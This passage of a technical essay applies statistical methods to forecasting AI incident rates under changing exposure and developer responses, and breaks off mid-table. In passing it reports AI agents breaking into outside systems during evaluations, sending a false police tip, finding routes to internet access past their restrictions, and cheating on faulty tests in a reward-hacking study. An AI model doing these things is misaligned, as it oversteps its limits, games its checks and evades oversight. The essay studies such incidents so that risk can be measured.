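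Suppose a growth curve puts the hazard of a severe incident at one per billion sessions, and an update raises it to ten per billion (invented figures). At 25 million sessions a quarter, there is an even chance that more than eight months will pass before the next severe incident. During that time, the forecast would keep falling.

Zhao and colleagues also warn that disengagements are a poor measure of danger. As the software improves, human drivers may pay less attention and miss situations in which they should take over. Disengagements would then fall partly because supervision had become worse.

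Extrapolation could support a safety claim if developers could show that each update made the system safer, but the team describes such an argument as "yet to be invented, perhaps infeasible". The team suggests a more modest use for growth curves, which is to supply the starting beliefs for conservative Bayesian bounds. Even then, predictions made from the curve with 99% confidence would need to have been right about 99% of the time, and researchers have rarely checked this.

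### Does twice the use cause twice the incidents?

The offset assumes that incidents are proportional to use. To test this, an analyst can estimate the coefficient on log exposure instead of keeping it at 1:

log μ = ρ log *E* + α + β*z*

If ρ is 1, the model is the same as before. Doubling use raises the expected count by 62% if ρ is 0.7 and by 146% if ρ is 1.3. If version 2 went from 10 million to 25 million sessions a quarter, the forecast would be 11 incidents with ρ = 0.7, 15 with ρ = 1 and 20 with ρ = 1.3. At 100 million sessions, the forecasts would range from 30 to 120. When ρ differs from 1, the model gives a different total for a quarter than for its three months added together, so the periods compared must be equally long.

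In other fields, the exponent is often below 1. *Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements* (Kolomiiets, 2026) studied 27,079 cases in which an aircraft, vehicle or person was wrongly on a runway at 565 US airports. The exponent ranged from 0.68 to 0.83 across four types of airport, and all four 90% intervals lay below 1. A rate per million flights therefore makes busy airports look safer than quiet ones, even if they are equally well run. For road accidents, *Safety-in-numbers* (Elvik and Goel, 2019) combined earlier studies and found exponents of about 0.40, which means that doubling traffic raises accidents by about 32%.

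Neither result shows what would happen if one AI system's use doubled. Nearly all the road studies compared different places at one time, so Elvik and Goel could not tell whether heavier traffic made roads safer or whether safer roads attracted more traffic. Comparing a popular chatbot with an obscure one would have the same problem. Random errors in the exposure figures also tend to push the estimated exponent towards zero, which is a serious concern when the only available figure is a rough proxy.

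For AI systems, the exponent could be above or below 1 for several reasons, one of which is that growth brings in new kinds of users. Suppose version 2's existing users keep their hazard of 0.6 per million sessions, but the 15 million additional sessions come from new users with a hazard of 1.2. The expected count is then 6 + 18 = 24 instead of 15, equivalent to an exponent of 1.5. If the developer can tell the two groups apart, it can avoid this by modeling each with its own exposure and hazard.

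A widely used system may also attract more attackers, because a method that works against it reaches more victims. This would raise the exponent if attacks grew faster than ordinary use. Reporting could lower the exponent. Journalists may cover the first few failures of a popular system and ignore later ones, so that recorded incidents grow more slowly than real ones.

Interactions between AI agents could also break proportionality. If every agent can affect every other, 10 agents form 45 pairs and 100 agents form 4,950, so the opportunities for trouble grow roughly with the square of the number of agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how cheating spreads among agents. In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent worked on a programming problem with a faulty test and could see the code of six neighbours. One agent in each network was set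 up to cheat by writing code that passed the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

This is good evidence that misbehaviour can spread, but weaker evidence for an exponent above 1. Team size made little difference when agents had no earlier work to look at. None of 155 agents cheated in teams of 7, and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. Each agent in the networks had only six neighbours, so the number of connections would grow in proportion to the number of agents. The spread also depended on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated. The experiments suggest that incidents among connected agents will come in clusters, whatever the exponent is.

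To estimate an exponent for a real system, a developer needs periods in which use changed but the model did not. The two quarters in the example don't meet this condition, because use and version changed together. If use rises steadily from month to month, its effect in the regression will also be hard to separate from a trend in the hazard.

### More variation than the Poisson model allows

In a Poisson model, the variance of a count equals its mean. Real counts usually vary more, and the standard remedy is the *negative binomial* model, in which

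variance = μ + μ²/φ

The smaller φ is, the greater the extra variation. The forecast of 4 to 32 incidents used this formula with φ = 6. In that forecast, the extra variation represented uncertainty about a single hazard, whereas in a regression it represents hazards that differ between periods or places for reasons the model leaves out.

Some apparent overdispersion disappears once the model accounts for exposure. In Kolomiiets's data, airports had an average of 2.83 incursions a year with a variance of 24.34, or 8.6 times the mean. Much of this variance came from pooling large and small airports. After the model allowed for traffic and for lasting differences between airports, φ was about 3. At the average count, this implies a variance of 5.5, about twice the mean.

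For deepfakes, the variance was 1.85 times what a Poisson model with exposure predicted, so Abraham and colleagues switched to a negative binomial. Of the values they tested for 1/φ, which sets the amount of extra variation, 0.5 fitted best, but they chose 1.5 because 0.5 left too little variation for their changepoint search. In a month with 13 expected incidents, the standard deviation is 3.6 under the Poisson model, 9.9 with 1/φ = 0.5 and 16.3 with 1/φ = 1.5. The higher value may suit a search for changes, but it would make forecast ranges much too wide.

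The negative binomial can also underestimate the probability of extreme counts. The highest count in Kolomiiets's data was 171 incursions at one airport in one year, while the highest count in datasets simulated from the fitted model averaged 90.

### One flaw in every copy

Millions of people may use identical copies of an AI model, so a single flaw can cause many incidents within days. The table uses invented figures to show two cases in which the expected number of incidents next quarter is 1. In the first, incidents are independent. In the second, they come from a flaw that occurs 0.1 times per quarter on average and causes 10 incidents each time.

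| | Chance of at least one incident | Chance of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Independent incidents | 63% | About 1 in 9 million |
| Shared flaw | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The average is the same, but the shared flaw makes a quiet quarter much more likely and a disastrous one vastly more likely. An analyst who assumes independence will therefore overestimate the chance of at least one incident and underestimate the chance of many. Shaffer and Voicu give an example of the first error. If 15 vulnerabilities are independent and each has a 2% chance of exploitation, the chance that attackers exploit at least one is 26%. If all 15 are in the same software component and attackers effectively exploit either all of them or none, the chance is about 2%, so assuming independence overstates the risk 13-fold.

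Comparing individual users or machines may not reveal a shared flaw. Hong and colleagues tested whether some cars had more disengagements than others after accounting for mileage, and found almost no difference within any company's fleet, as one would expect if the cars ran the same software. But this test could miss a software fault that raised every car's rate at once. To find one, an analyst would have to look for periods when incidents rose across the fleet.

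A forecaster can model clusters of incidents by estimating how often new flaws appear and, separately, how many incidents each one causes. More use may affect the two differently. If flaws appear at the same rate regardless of use and the developer always takes three days to fix one, doubling use doubles the incidents per flaw. If the developer instead fixes a flaw after the tenth report, incidents per flaw stay roughly the same, but heavier use may expose flaws sooner. The developer has to record which incidents had the same cause to tell these cases apart.

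## When developers change exposure in response to incidents and test results

Developers influence both the past exposure used to estimate a hazard and the future exposure used to forecast incidents, often in response to what they learn about the hazard from incidents and tests. The usual formula, incidents divided by exposure, works for some of these responses, but in other cases it leads to a forecast that is too low by a factor of three or more.

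Anthropic's handling of its internal tests in 2026 shows how a developer responds over time. Some of these tests connected Claude models to the live internet, sometimes by mistake. Exposure here is the number of test runs with such a connection.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | First of three incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations |
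| July 18 | Claude Haiku 4.5 sends the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police during another evaluation |
| July 23 | Anthropic starts reviewing transcripts and stops all cybersecurity evaluations the same day |
| August 31 | Anthropic reports that external cybersecurity evaluations have resumed with new safeguards |
| September 28 | Anthropic discovers the false tip |
| October 9 | Anthropic discloses the tip and other cases, and cuts live internet access in all internal evaluations |

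The April and July 23 entries come from Anthropic's own account, and the date of the false tip comes from the Philadelphia police. According to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, an incident at OpenAI prompted the review, which found the three break-ins among more than 141,000 runs. Anthropic's first response was fairly narrow. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, more briefly, its internal ones. It also tried to lower the hazard per run with a program, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that detects attempts to escape the test environment, blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

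The October response was broader. Anthropic cut live internet access until it could establish that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Moon (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* that the company also dropped some evaluations and moved others offline or rebuilt them. The suspension applied to internal evaluations, so forecasters can learn little from it about customers' use.

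When a developer responds matters as much as what it decides to do. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives September 28 as the date Anthropic found the police tip, 72 days after Claude sent it. Anthropic made the wider cut 11 days later. A forecaster who assumed Anthropic would react to incidents immediately would have predicted too little exposure for the whole summer. A realistic response rule has to depend on when the developer learns of an incident.

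### When the usual estimate still works

Suppose a developer halves the use of a system after every incident. The Poisson formula no longer gives the right distribution for the total count, but an analyst can still estimate the hazard per use from these data, thanks to a result that the statistician Odd Aalen developed in the 1970s. Aalen, Andersen and colleagues (2010), in *History of applications of martingales in survival analysis*, call it the *multiplicative intensity model*:

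λ(*t*) = α(*t*) × *Y*(*t*)

Here *Y*(*t*) is the observed exposure and α(*t*) is an unknown rate, so this is the earlier formula *x*(*t*) × *h*(*t*) in different notation. In a medical study, *Y*(*t*) is the number of patients still at risk, which falls whenever one of them dies. The model was therefore built for exposure that depends on past events. *Posterior concentration rates for counting processes with Aalen multiplicative intensities* (2014) gives the general condition that exposure must be non-negative and *predictable*, meaning that the history up to any moment determines the exposure at that moment. Halving use after each incident satisfies this condition.

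Given the past, the expected number of incidents in the next brief interval d*t* is *x*(*t*)*h*(*t*)d*t*. Dividing by *x*(*t*) leaves *h*(*t*)d*t*, however the developer arrived at *x*(*t*). The *Nelson-Aalen estimator* therefore estimates the hazard accumulated over a period by adding up 1/*x* over all the incidents, with *x* taken at the time of each one. Its error is a *martingale*, which means that the next change in the error averages zero whatever has happened so far.

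For example, a hypothetical system runs at 4 million uses a day for 10 days until its first incident, at 2 million a day for 10 days until its second, and at 1 million a day for 10 more days without another. The Nelson-Aalen sum is 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75. Dividing this by 30 days gives an average hazard of 0.025 incidents per million uses. Dividing the two incidents by the 70 million total uses gives 0.029. The estimates differ because the first weights every day equally and the second weights every use equally.

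The likelihood, which is the probability of the data seen as a function of the unknown hazard, also keeps its form. For a constant hazard *h*, with *n* incidents in total exposure *E*, it is proportional to

*h*^*n* e^(−*hE*)

and is highest at *h* = *n*/*E*. The developer's decisions have probabilities too, but these form a separate factor. If the decisions depend only on the recorded past, that factor does not contain *h* and the analyst can ignore it. The regressions in the previous section therefore remain valid for a developer who reacts to recorded incidents.

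Analysts can also pool data from customers who run the same system. *Posterior concentration rates for empirical Bayes procedures* (2014) notes that observing *n* independent Poisson processes with the same rate is equivalent to observing one process with *n* times the exposure. The customers' incidents would not be independent if a flaw affected every customer at once.

### Stopping after a few incidents

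The usual estimate can still be too high on average when incidents are few. Aalen and colleagues' result applies to the accumulated hazard and does not extend to the ratio *n*/*E* when *E* is random.

Suppose a developer stops a system at the *k*-th incident. With a constant hazard *h*, the gaps between incidents, measured in uses, are independent and average 1/*h*. The total exposure up to the *k*-th incident then has a gamma distribution with shape *k* and rate *h*. For *k* of 2 or more, the average of 1/*E* under this distribution is *h*/(*k* − 1), so the average of the estimate *k*/*E* is

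*h* × *k*/(*k* − 1)

| Use stops at incident | Average estimate, as a multiple of the true hazard | Chance that the estimate is more than double the true hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | Infinite | 39% |
| 2nd | 2 | 26% |
| 3rd | 1.5 | 19% |
| 5th | 1.25 | 11% |
| 10th | 1.11 | 3% |

The average estimate is infinite for *k* = 1 because an incident occasionally comes almost immediately, which gives an enormous estimate. Early incidents end the trial before more use can bring the estimate down, while a trial without them continues.

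A simple correction is to leave out the incident that triggered the stop but keep all the exposure. The resulting estimate, (*k* − 1)/*E*, equals the true rate on average when *k* is 2 or more. When *k* is 1, the estimate is always zero and therefore uninformative.

The correction works only for this stopping rule. If the developer instead stops at the second incident or at the end of a planned trial, whichever comes first, the usual estimate averages (2 − e^(−*m*)) times the true hazard, where *m* is the number of incidents expected in the full trial. When *m* is 1, the factor is 1.63. Dividing by 2, the correction for *k* = 2, would then make the estimate too low on average.

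Pooling data across systems quickly reduces the problem. If 100 systems with the same hazard each stop at their first incident, dividing the 100 incidents by their combined exposure overstates the hazard by a factor of 100/99 on average, or about 1%. Averaging the systems' separate rates instead would make the average estimate infinite again.

Statisticians disagree about whether a single result needs correcting. Two incidents in 5 million uses give the same likelihood whether the developer planned 5 million uses or stopped at the second incident. A Bayesian analyst, who combines the likelihood with a starting belief about the hazard, therefore reaches the same conclusion in both cases. The bias appears when someone repeats the procedure many times and averages the estimates, so it matters most to a regulator or insurer who compiles estimates from many developers.

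Anthropic's evaluations had three break-ins in 141,000 runs, or about 2.1 per 100,000. If Anthropic had followed the simple stopping rule and ended testing at the third break-in, the corrected rate would be 1.4 per 100,000. But the first break-in happened in April and testing continued until the review in July, so the break-ins did not directly end the testing, and the correction would probably be too large. The choice of denominator is a bigger problem because the environments were supposed to have no internet connection. If most of them had none, the hazard per connected run was far higher than 2.1 per 100,000.

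### When the developer knows more than the record shows

The estimate becomes unreliable when developers use private knowledge of the hazard to set exposure. Aalen and colleagues discuss the equivalent problem in medical studies, where researchers stop observing some patients early. The usual methods remain valid if the timing of patients' departures is unrelated to their risk. If doctors remove the sickest patients from a study, the disease will look milder than it is among those who remain.

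Developers similarly test a model before release and restrict it if the results are bad. In this invented example, a developer has two models and its private tests reveal the hazard of each.

| | Model A | Model B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hazard (incidents per million uses) | 1 | 10 | |
| Past uses | 10 million | 1 million | 11 million |
| Expected past incidents | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Expected incidents if each gets 10 million uses | 10 | 100 | 110 |

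An outsider who cannot tell the models apart sees about 20 incidents in 11 million uses, or 1.8 per million. If each model now gets 10 million uses, the outsider will forecast 20 × 1.8 = 36 incidents, but the expected number is 110.

The pooled rate averages the two hazards, weighted by past use, and the developer used the dangerous model very little. The forecast of 36 incidents for 20 million uses would be correct if future use stayed in the same ten-to-one ratio, but it fails because the developer changes its policy. More data collected under the old policy would not fix it. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who warned that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

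Estimating each model's hazard separately solves the problem here, since 10 incidents are enough for a rough estimate of each. In practice, incident records often omit the model's name, and many versions have no recorded incidents. The hazard can also vary within one model, and a developer may restrict only a group of users it knows to be risky.

Estimating the exposure exponent from the previous section would make the forecast worse. Model A was used ten times as much as model B and had the same number of incidents, so a regression across the two would give an exponent of 0. The analyst would conclude that use has no effect on incidents and forecast 10 incidents for each model, or 20 in total.

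The forecast can also be too high. If customers prefer the more dangerous model, perhaps because it is more capable, past use might be 1 million for model A and 10 million for model B. The pooled rate would then be 9.2 per million and the forecast would be 184, although the true expectation is still 110.

Private knowledge also makes conditional forecasts ambiguous. Suppose half of a developer's new models average 1 incident per million uses and half average 10, and the developer allows 10 million uses only for models that its tests show to be in the safer half. Someone who learns that a model is getting 10 million uses should expect 10 incidents. If the developer's owners instead ordered it to give every model 10 million uses without testing, the expected number would be 55 per model. Both are forecasts "given 10 million uses", so a forecaster has to state who chooses the exposure and what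 they know at the time.

OpenAI restricted its training in 2026 partly because of such private tests. In July, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then reduced the models' internet connections but kept some for services such as logging. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI then had AI agents look for weaknesses in the remaining services. The agents found ways to get limited internet access through almost every one. OpenAI paused its most advanced training in late September, after an agent reached an outside chatbot, and resumed in October with internet access blocked. Before OpenAI published these results, an outsider could have seen the reduced exposure without knowing how much danger OpenAI had found in its tests.

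### Correcting for private knowledge

The most direct remedy is to record the test results behind each release decision. In the two-model example, labeling the model that failed its test would let the analyst estimate separate hazards of 1 and 10 per million and forecast 110 incidents. The record must include every result that influenced the decision, as the result stood at the time. If managers also acted on an engineer's unrecorded informal warning, the estimate could still be wrong.

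If the developer never allows more than 1 million uses of a model that fails its test, even a perfect record contains no example of such a model at 10 million uses. The forecast of 100 incidents for model B then depends on assuming that incidents are proportional to use.

Test results are harder to adjust for when a developer's earlier decisions affect them. Suppose a bad result in March leads a developer to tighten access in April. Attackers lose interest, May's result improves and the developer loosens access in June. An analyst who ignores the test results will confuse the effect of access with the danger that led to the restriction. But adding the results to a regression removes part of the effect of April's restriction, because some of that effect works through May's result. Epidemiologists call this *time-varying confounding*.

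James Robins, an epidemiologist and statistician, developed several methods for this problem. One of them weights each observation by 1 divided by the probability that the decision-maker would have acted as it did, given the record at the time. In the invented example below, the developer tests 100 models and makes one decision about each, usually following the test result.

| | Passed | Failed |
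|---|---|---|
| Models | 50 | 50 |
| Models released to 10 million uses | 45 | 5 |
| Probability of such a release | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Expected incidents per release | 10 | 100 |
| Weight | 1.11 | 10 |

The 50 released models average (45 × 10 + 5 × 100) / 50 = 19 incidents each. With the weights, the 45 models that passed count as 50 and the 5 that failed also count as 50, so the average becomes 55, which is the correct expectation if the developer released all 100.

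Weighting requires the same complete record of test results. It also requires that some failed models were widely released, or there would be none to weight. When these exceptions are rare, a few models dominate the estimate. Here the 50 released models provide about as much precision as 18 equally weighted ones. With a series of decisions, the analyst multiplies their probabilities and weights each model by the inverse of the product, so a model that received three decisions with a probability of 0.1 each would have a weight of 1,000.

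**Joint models.** If nobody outside the company can see the test results, an analyst can model the decisions and the incidents together. A simple version gives each model a hidden danger level *u*:

log hazard = α + *u*

log exposure = γ − δ*u* + other influences

The parameter δ describes how strongly the developer restricts dangerous models. In the two-model example it is 1, because a tenfold increase in hazard led to a tenfold cut in use. The method treats a restriction as evidence of danger. Suppose a third model is capped at 1 million uses and has had no incidents yet. At 10 million uses, the pooled rate would predict 18 incidents, while a joint model with δ = 1 and no other influences on exposure would predict 100.

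Developers also restrict models for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power, which weakens this approach. When data are sparse, the estimate of δ depends heavily on assumptions about these other influences and about how *u* varies, so it is better to show the forecast for several values of δ. The theory is also harder. Aalen and colleagues explain that hidden differences between individuals take the problem partly outside martingale methods, because later events carry information about the earlier danger.

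**Natural experiments.** The analyst can avoid modelling the developer's decisions if exposure changes for a reason unrelated to the hazard. A power failure at a data centre or a launch that reaches regions in random order might cause such a change. If a developer opens a model to 10 of 20 regions chosen by lottery, the number of incidents per use in those regions is a fair estimate of the number per use across all 20. The other 10 show how many similar incidents happen without the model. Because use changes while the model stays the same, the comparison can also help estimate the exposure exponent.

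Outages provide little evidence about how exposure affects incidents. A system with 30 incidents a month would have, on average, half an incident fewer during a 12-hour outage, which is too small a drop to distinguish from chance. Users may also postpone risky tasks until the service returns. Staggered launches are more informative, but only if the developer does not start with the regions or customers it considers safest.

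Most of the large recent changes in exposure were responses to incidents or perceived danger. The driverless-car companies Cruise and Waymo paused after incidents. In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. PBS calls the order a security directive, which suggests that officials acted because they thought the models were dangerous.

Comparing recorded incidents before and after Anthropic's October 9 suspension would mix the effects of fewer connected runs, better blocking, more searching and stricter reporting. The suspension followed incidents, and on the same day, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, US officials began requiring AI companies to notify the parties affected by security incidents. Anthropic was also still searching old transcripts and had introduced new tools to block unsafe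 actions. The Tribune notes that these tools stopped all the reported cases when the company tested them, but those were cases it already knew about.

### Forecasts that change the decision

A forecast can itself change exposure. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues named this problem *performative prediction* in machine learning. They call a prediction rule *stable* if it is the best rule for the data that arise after people respond to it.

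Take version 2 from the previous section, with a hazard of 0.6 incidents per million sessions and 25 million sessions planned for the next quarter. Without any response, the forecast is 15 incidents. Now suppose the developer cuts planned use by 1 million sessions for every incident forecast. A forecast of 15 reduces use to 10 million, and the expected count falls to 6. But if the forecaster publishes 6, use rises to 19 million and the expected count to 11.4. The stable forecast *f* satisfies

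*f* = 0.6 × (25 − *f*)

which gives *f* = 9.4. A forecaster who keeps revising the number in this way will eventually reach it.

If the developer reacts more strongly, repeated revisions to the forecast may never settle. Suppose the developer cuts 2 million sessions for each forecast incident. A forecast of 15 then stops all use, so no incidents occur. Revising the forecast to 0 restores the full 25 million sessions and leads to 15 incidents, so the revisions keep alternating between 0 and 15. A forecast of 6.8 is stable, but the forecaster has to calculate it from the developer's response rule. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the predictions and the error measure is smooth and strongly convex.

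Sometimes no stable forecast exists. Suppose the developer cancels the release if the forecast is above 10 and goes ahead otherwise. Any forecast above 10 leads to zero incidents, and any forecast of 10 or less leads to about 15. A forecast just above 10 would be wrong by about 10, while a forecast of exactly 10 would be wrong by about 5 on average. Rewarding a forecaster only for accuracy is then dangerous, because the forecaster would publish 10, which lets the release go ahead, while knowing that about 15 incidents will follow.

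Conditional forecasts avoid this problem. A forecast of "15 incidents if the developer releases the model, none if it cancels" can be right whatever the developer decides. But such forecasts are hard to check, because only one of the two outcomes will happen. If developers release only the models with low forecasts, there will be hardly any data for testing high ones. A developer could release a small random share of the models it would otherwise hold back, and the analyst could weight the results as Robins's method does. That would be reasonable for minor harms but indefensible for catastrophic ones.

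The fair way to check a forecast is to recalculate it for the exposure that actually occurred, rather than credit the forecaster with preventing harm every time a frightening forecast fails to come true. If the developer responds to the forecast of 15 incidents by cutting use from 25 million to 5 million sessions, the recalculated forecast is 3. If 3 incidents then occur, the original hazard estimate looks sound, even though the published forecast was five times the result. If 9 occur, the published forecast is closer to the result than it would have been with 3, but the hazard estimate was probably too low. Even allowing for the uncertainty from having only six past incidents, the probability of 9 or more would be about 1.7%.

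### A simulated market

A developer is only one of the parties that respond to incidents. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers, a regulator, four types of funder and the news media over 40 monthly rounds. In the main version, language models made the decisions for the developers, regulator and funders, while fixed rules governed the customers and media.

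In the simulation, developers divide their budgets each month among research, safety and product work. More spending on safety lowers the probability of an incident. The simulation averages spending over three months, so a developer that spends more on safety after an incident gets the full benefit only after a delay. Half of incidents are minor, 31% are moderate, 12% are major and 7% are critical. After learning of an incident, customers may switch developers, the regulator may intervene, and funders may change how much money they provide.

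In one run, the leading developer gained market share until month 25, when a critical incident reduced its share by 36 percentage points in a single month. The regulator ordered an audit five months later, and by month 40 the company's share had recovered to only about 68%. Its exposure fell because customers left, without the company deciding to restrict access. Much of that use would have moved to competitors, so a forecast for the whole industry would need the competitors' hazards too.

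These numbers are not evidence about real incident rates, because the team chose the severity shares and the link between safety spending and incidents. The team rates each structural assumption as calibrated, anchored in outside evidence or stipulated, and states that the simulation "predicts no real market". Its experiments concern the design of AI benchmarks, so they do not test the incident model. The simulation also leaves out the internal tests that developers use when deciding whether to release a model, so it cannot show how much private test results distort hazard estimates.

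## Exceedance probabilities for a planned deployment

Before a release, a developer or regulator may want to know the chance that a system will cause at least one incident above a given severity within a year. In *Engineering Seismic Risk Analysis*, Cornell (1968) developed a way to calculate this chance for earthquakes, which became standard in seismology. The method also works for AI systems if the system's planned use over time is added as an input.

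### The seismic hazard integral

Cornell's method starts with the sources of earthquakes near a site, such as faults. Suppose a source produces earthquakes as a Poisson process with a rate of ν a year, and each one independently has a probability *p* of shaking the site harder than some level *y*. The earthquakes that do so are then also a Poisson process, with a rate of *p*ν. Rates from independent sources add up, so

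yearly rate of shaking above *y* = sum over sources of νᵢ × *p*ᵢ(*y*)

The integral is inside *p*ᵢ(*y*). A source can produce earthquakes of many magnitudes *m* at many distances *r*, so *p*ᵢ(*y*) is an average over all of them, weighted by how likely each one is:

*p*ᵢ(*y*) = ∫∫ P(shaking > *y*, given *m* and *r*) *f*ᵢ(*m*) *f*ᵢ(*r*) d*r* d*m*

The first term is a probability because two earthquakes of the same magnitude and distance can shake a site very differently.

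Baker gives an example with two faults, each of which produces only one size of earthquake. Shaking is measured in *g*, the acceleration due to gravity.

| | Fault A | Fault B |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude and distance | 6.5 at 10 km | 7.5 at 20 km |
| Earthquakes per year | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Chance that one exceeds 0.38*g* | 50% | 76% |
| Chance that one exceeds 1*g* | 4.3% | 15.8% |
| Yearly rate above 1*g* | 0.00043 | 0.00032 |

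The total rate of shaking above 1*g* is 0.00075 a year. Fault B produces only a sixth of the earthquakes, but it accounts for 23% of the shaking above 0.38*g* and 42% of the shaking above 1*g*. Similarly, a type of AI failure that makes up a tiny share of recorded incidents could account for most of the risk of catastrophe.

Repeating the calculation for many levels of shaking gives an *exceedance curve*. Cornell preferred a curve to a single figure such as the "maximum credible" intensity because engineers can see from the curve how quickly the risk falls as they strengthen a building. Baker adds that the search for a worst case has no natural end, since someone can always propose a larger plausible earthquake.

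### The formula for an exposure plan

Cornell's main formula assumes a constant rate, but the paper also gives a version in which the rate changes over time. For an AI system, the rate in each period is the planned exposure *x*ₜ multiplied by the hazard per use *h*ₜ. If *q*ₜ(*s*) is the chance that an incident's severity passes *s*, then

P(at least one incident above *s*) = 1 − exp(−sum over periods of *x*ₜ × *h*ₜ × *q*ₜ(*s*))

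This formula is adapted from Cornell's and is not a published model of AI risk. If a system can fail in several ways, each with its own hazard and severity, the sum also runs over the types of failure. The result is a forecast conditional on the planned deployment. Seismologists also need conditional forecasts for earthquakes caused by pumping fluid underground, because the operator controls the pumping rate.

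Suppose a model causes 2 serious incidents per billion sessions (an invented figure). The developer is choosing between two deployment plans. One holds volume at 50 million sessions a month, and the other starts at that level and doubles the monthly volume each quarter.

| | Flat use | Use doubles each quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in the year | 600 million | 2.25 billion |
| Expected serious incidents | 1.2 | 4.5 |
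| Chance of at least one | 70% | 99% |

Engineers often convert such results into a *return period*, which Cornell defines as 1 divided by the yearly chance of exceedance. A flood with a 1% chance each year has a return period of 100 years. When the rate is low and constant, the return period is also roughly the average wait between events.

The return period loses this plain meaning if exposure changes. For a serious incident with the example model, it would be 42 years in a trial with 1 million sessions a month, but 10 months at 50 million sessions a month. A return period calculated at launch would also mislead anyone following the doubling plan. The chance of a first incident would reach 50% after 6.9 months at the launch rate, but after 5.0 months under the plan. If the developer retires the model after a year of flat use, there is a 30% chance that the first incident never happens,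 so there is no average wait to report. It is clearer to state the dates, the plan and the probability.

### Adding a response rule

Suppose the developer will permanently stop the system after the first serious incident. Under flat use, the chance of at least one incident is still 70%, because the developer follows the original plan until then. The chance of two or more falls from 34% to zero, and the expected number of incidents falls from 1.2 to 0.70.

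Assuming an immediate stop is optimistic, since Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip. A two-month delay makes a large difference, especially when use is growing.

| Response to the first incident | Chance of two or more, flat use | Chance of two or more, doubling use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 94% |
| Permanent stop after two months | 12% | 45% |
| Immediate permanent stop | 0% | 0% |

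A response rule can lower the chance of a first serious incident only if an earlier event, such as a near miss, triggers it. Suppose near misses happen ten times as often as serious incidents, and the developer permanently halves use after the first near miss. Under the flat plan, the chance of at least one serious incident falls from 70% to 48%. For more complicated rules, a forecaster can simulate the year thousands of times, drawing incidents at random and changing exposure as the rule requires.

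Some responses act while an incident is under way. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (Todowede, 2026) adapts the hazard integral to Great Britain's electricity grid, whose frequency drops below its normal 50 Hz when a power station or cable suddenly fails. Operators can limit the drop by using fast reserves of power and automatically disconnecting customers. In the model, these controls cut the rate of drops below 49.2 Hz from 0.93 to 0.21 a year. Todowede notes that earthquake analysis has no direct counterpart to these controls.

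For AI, the closest equivalent is a monitor that halts an agent in the middle of a harmful task. It lowers *q*(*s*), the chance that an incident becomes severe, whereas cutting access afterwards lowers *x*, the later exposure. A forecast should include both. The 77% calls for caution, though, because it is modelled rather than measured. The same model predicts 2.26 drops below 49.5 Hz a year, but the grid had only 2 in about 12 years. Changes to the grid over that time may explain part of the gap.

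### When the hazard and the plan are uncertain

The calculations so far treat the hazard of 2 per billion as known. Suppose instead that the expected count under flat use still averages 1.2, but the forecaster's belief about it follows an exponential distribution. This is the gamma distribution from the earlier forecast for version 2, with a shape parameter of 1 instead of 6, so it represents about as much evidence as a single incident. With a mean of μ, the chance of at least *k* incidents becomes

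(μ / (1 + μ))^*k*

| Serious incidents in the year | Known hazard | Uncertain hazard |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 70% | 55% |
| At least 2 | 34% | 30% |
| At least 3 | 12% | 16% |
| At least 5 | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| At least 10 | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 430 |

Uncertainty about the expected count raises the chance of a year with no incidents and the chance of a year with many. The true expected count has a 63% chance of being below 1.2, which makes a first incident less likely, and a 5% chance of being above 3.6, which makes large counts much more likely.

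The forecaster must use the same hazard for the whole year, because a hazard that is high in January will also be high in June unless the developer changes the model. Calculating each month's chance from the exponential belief and then treating the months as independent would give a 68% chance of at least one incident instead of 55%.

Seismologists represent this kind of uncertainty with a *logic tree*. Each branch is one set of assumptions, weighted by how much the analysts believe in it. Baker says they typically average the rates across the branches. This works well for rare earthquakes, but here it would give 70% instead of 55%, so an AI forecaster should average the probabilities.

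The same averaging over exposure plans gives an unconditional forecast. The weights in this table are invented, and the hazard is uncertain as before.

| Plan | Weight | At least 1 incident | At least 5 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat use | 60% | 55% | 4.8% |
| Use doubles each quarter | 30% | 82% | 37% |
| Release cancelled | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Unconditional forecast | | 57% | 14% |

The doubling plan has a weight of only 30% but accounts for almost 80% of the chance of five or more incidents. Someone worried about a very bad year should therefore put much of their effort into forecasting growth. The table assumes the developer does not use private knowledge of the hazard to choose the plan.

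### Heavy-tailed severity

The formula also needs *q*(*s*), the chance that an incident passes a given severity. For losses above a high threshold *u*, statisticians often use the *generalized Pareto distribution*, which approximates the upper tail of most common distributions:

P(loss > *s*, given that it is above *u*) = (1 + ξ(*s* − *u*)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the size of typical losses above the threshold, and the shape ξ sets how quickly larger losses become rare. If ξ is negative, losses have an upper limit. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and if ξ is 1 or more, the average loss is infinite.

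In the next table, every serious incident costs at least $1 million, σ is also $1 million, and the flat plan produces 1.2 expected incidents with a known hazard. All the figures are invented.

| | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 1 |
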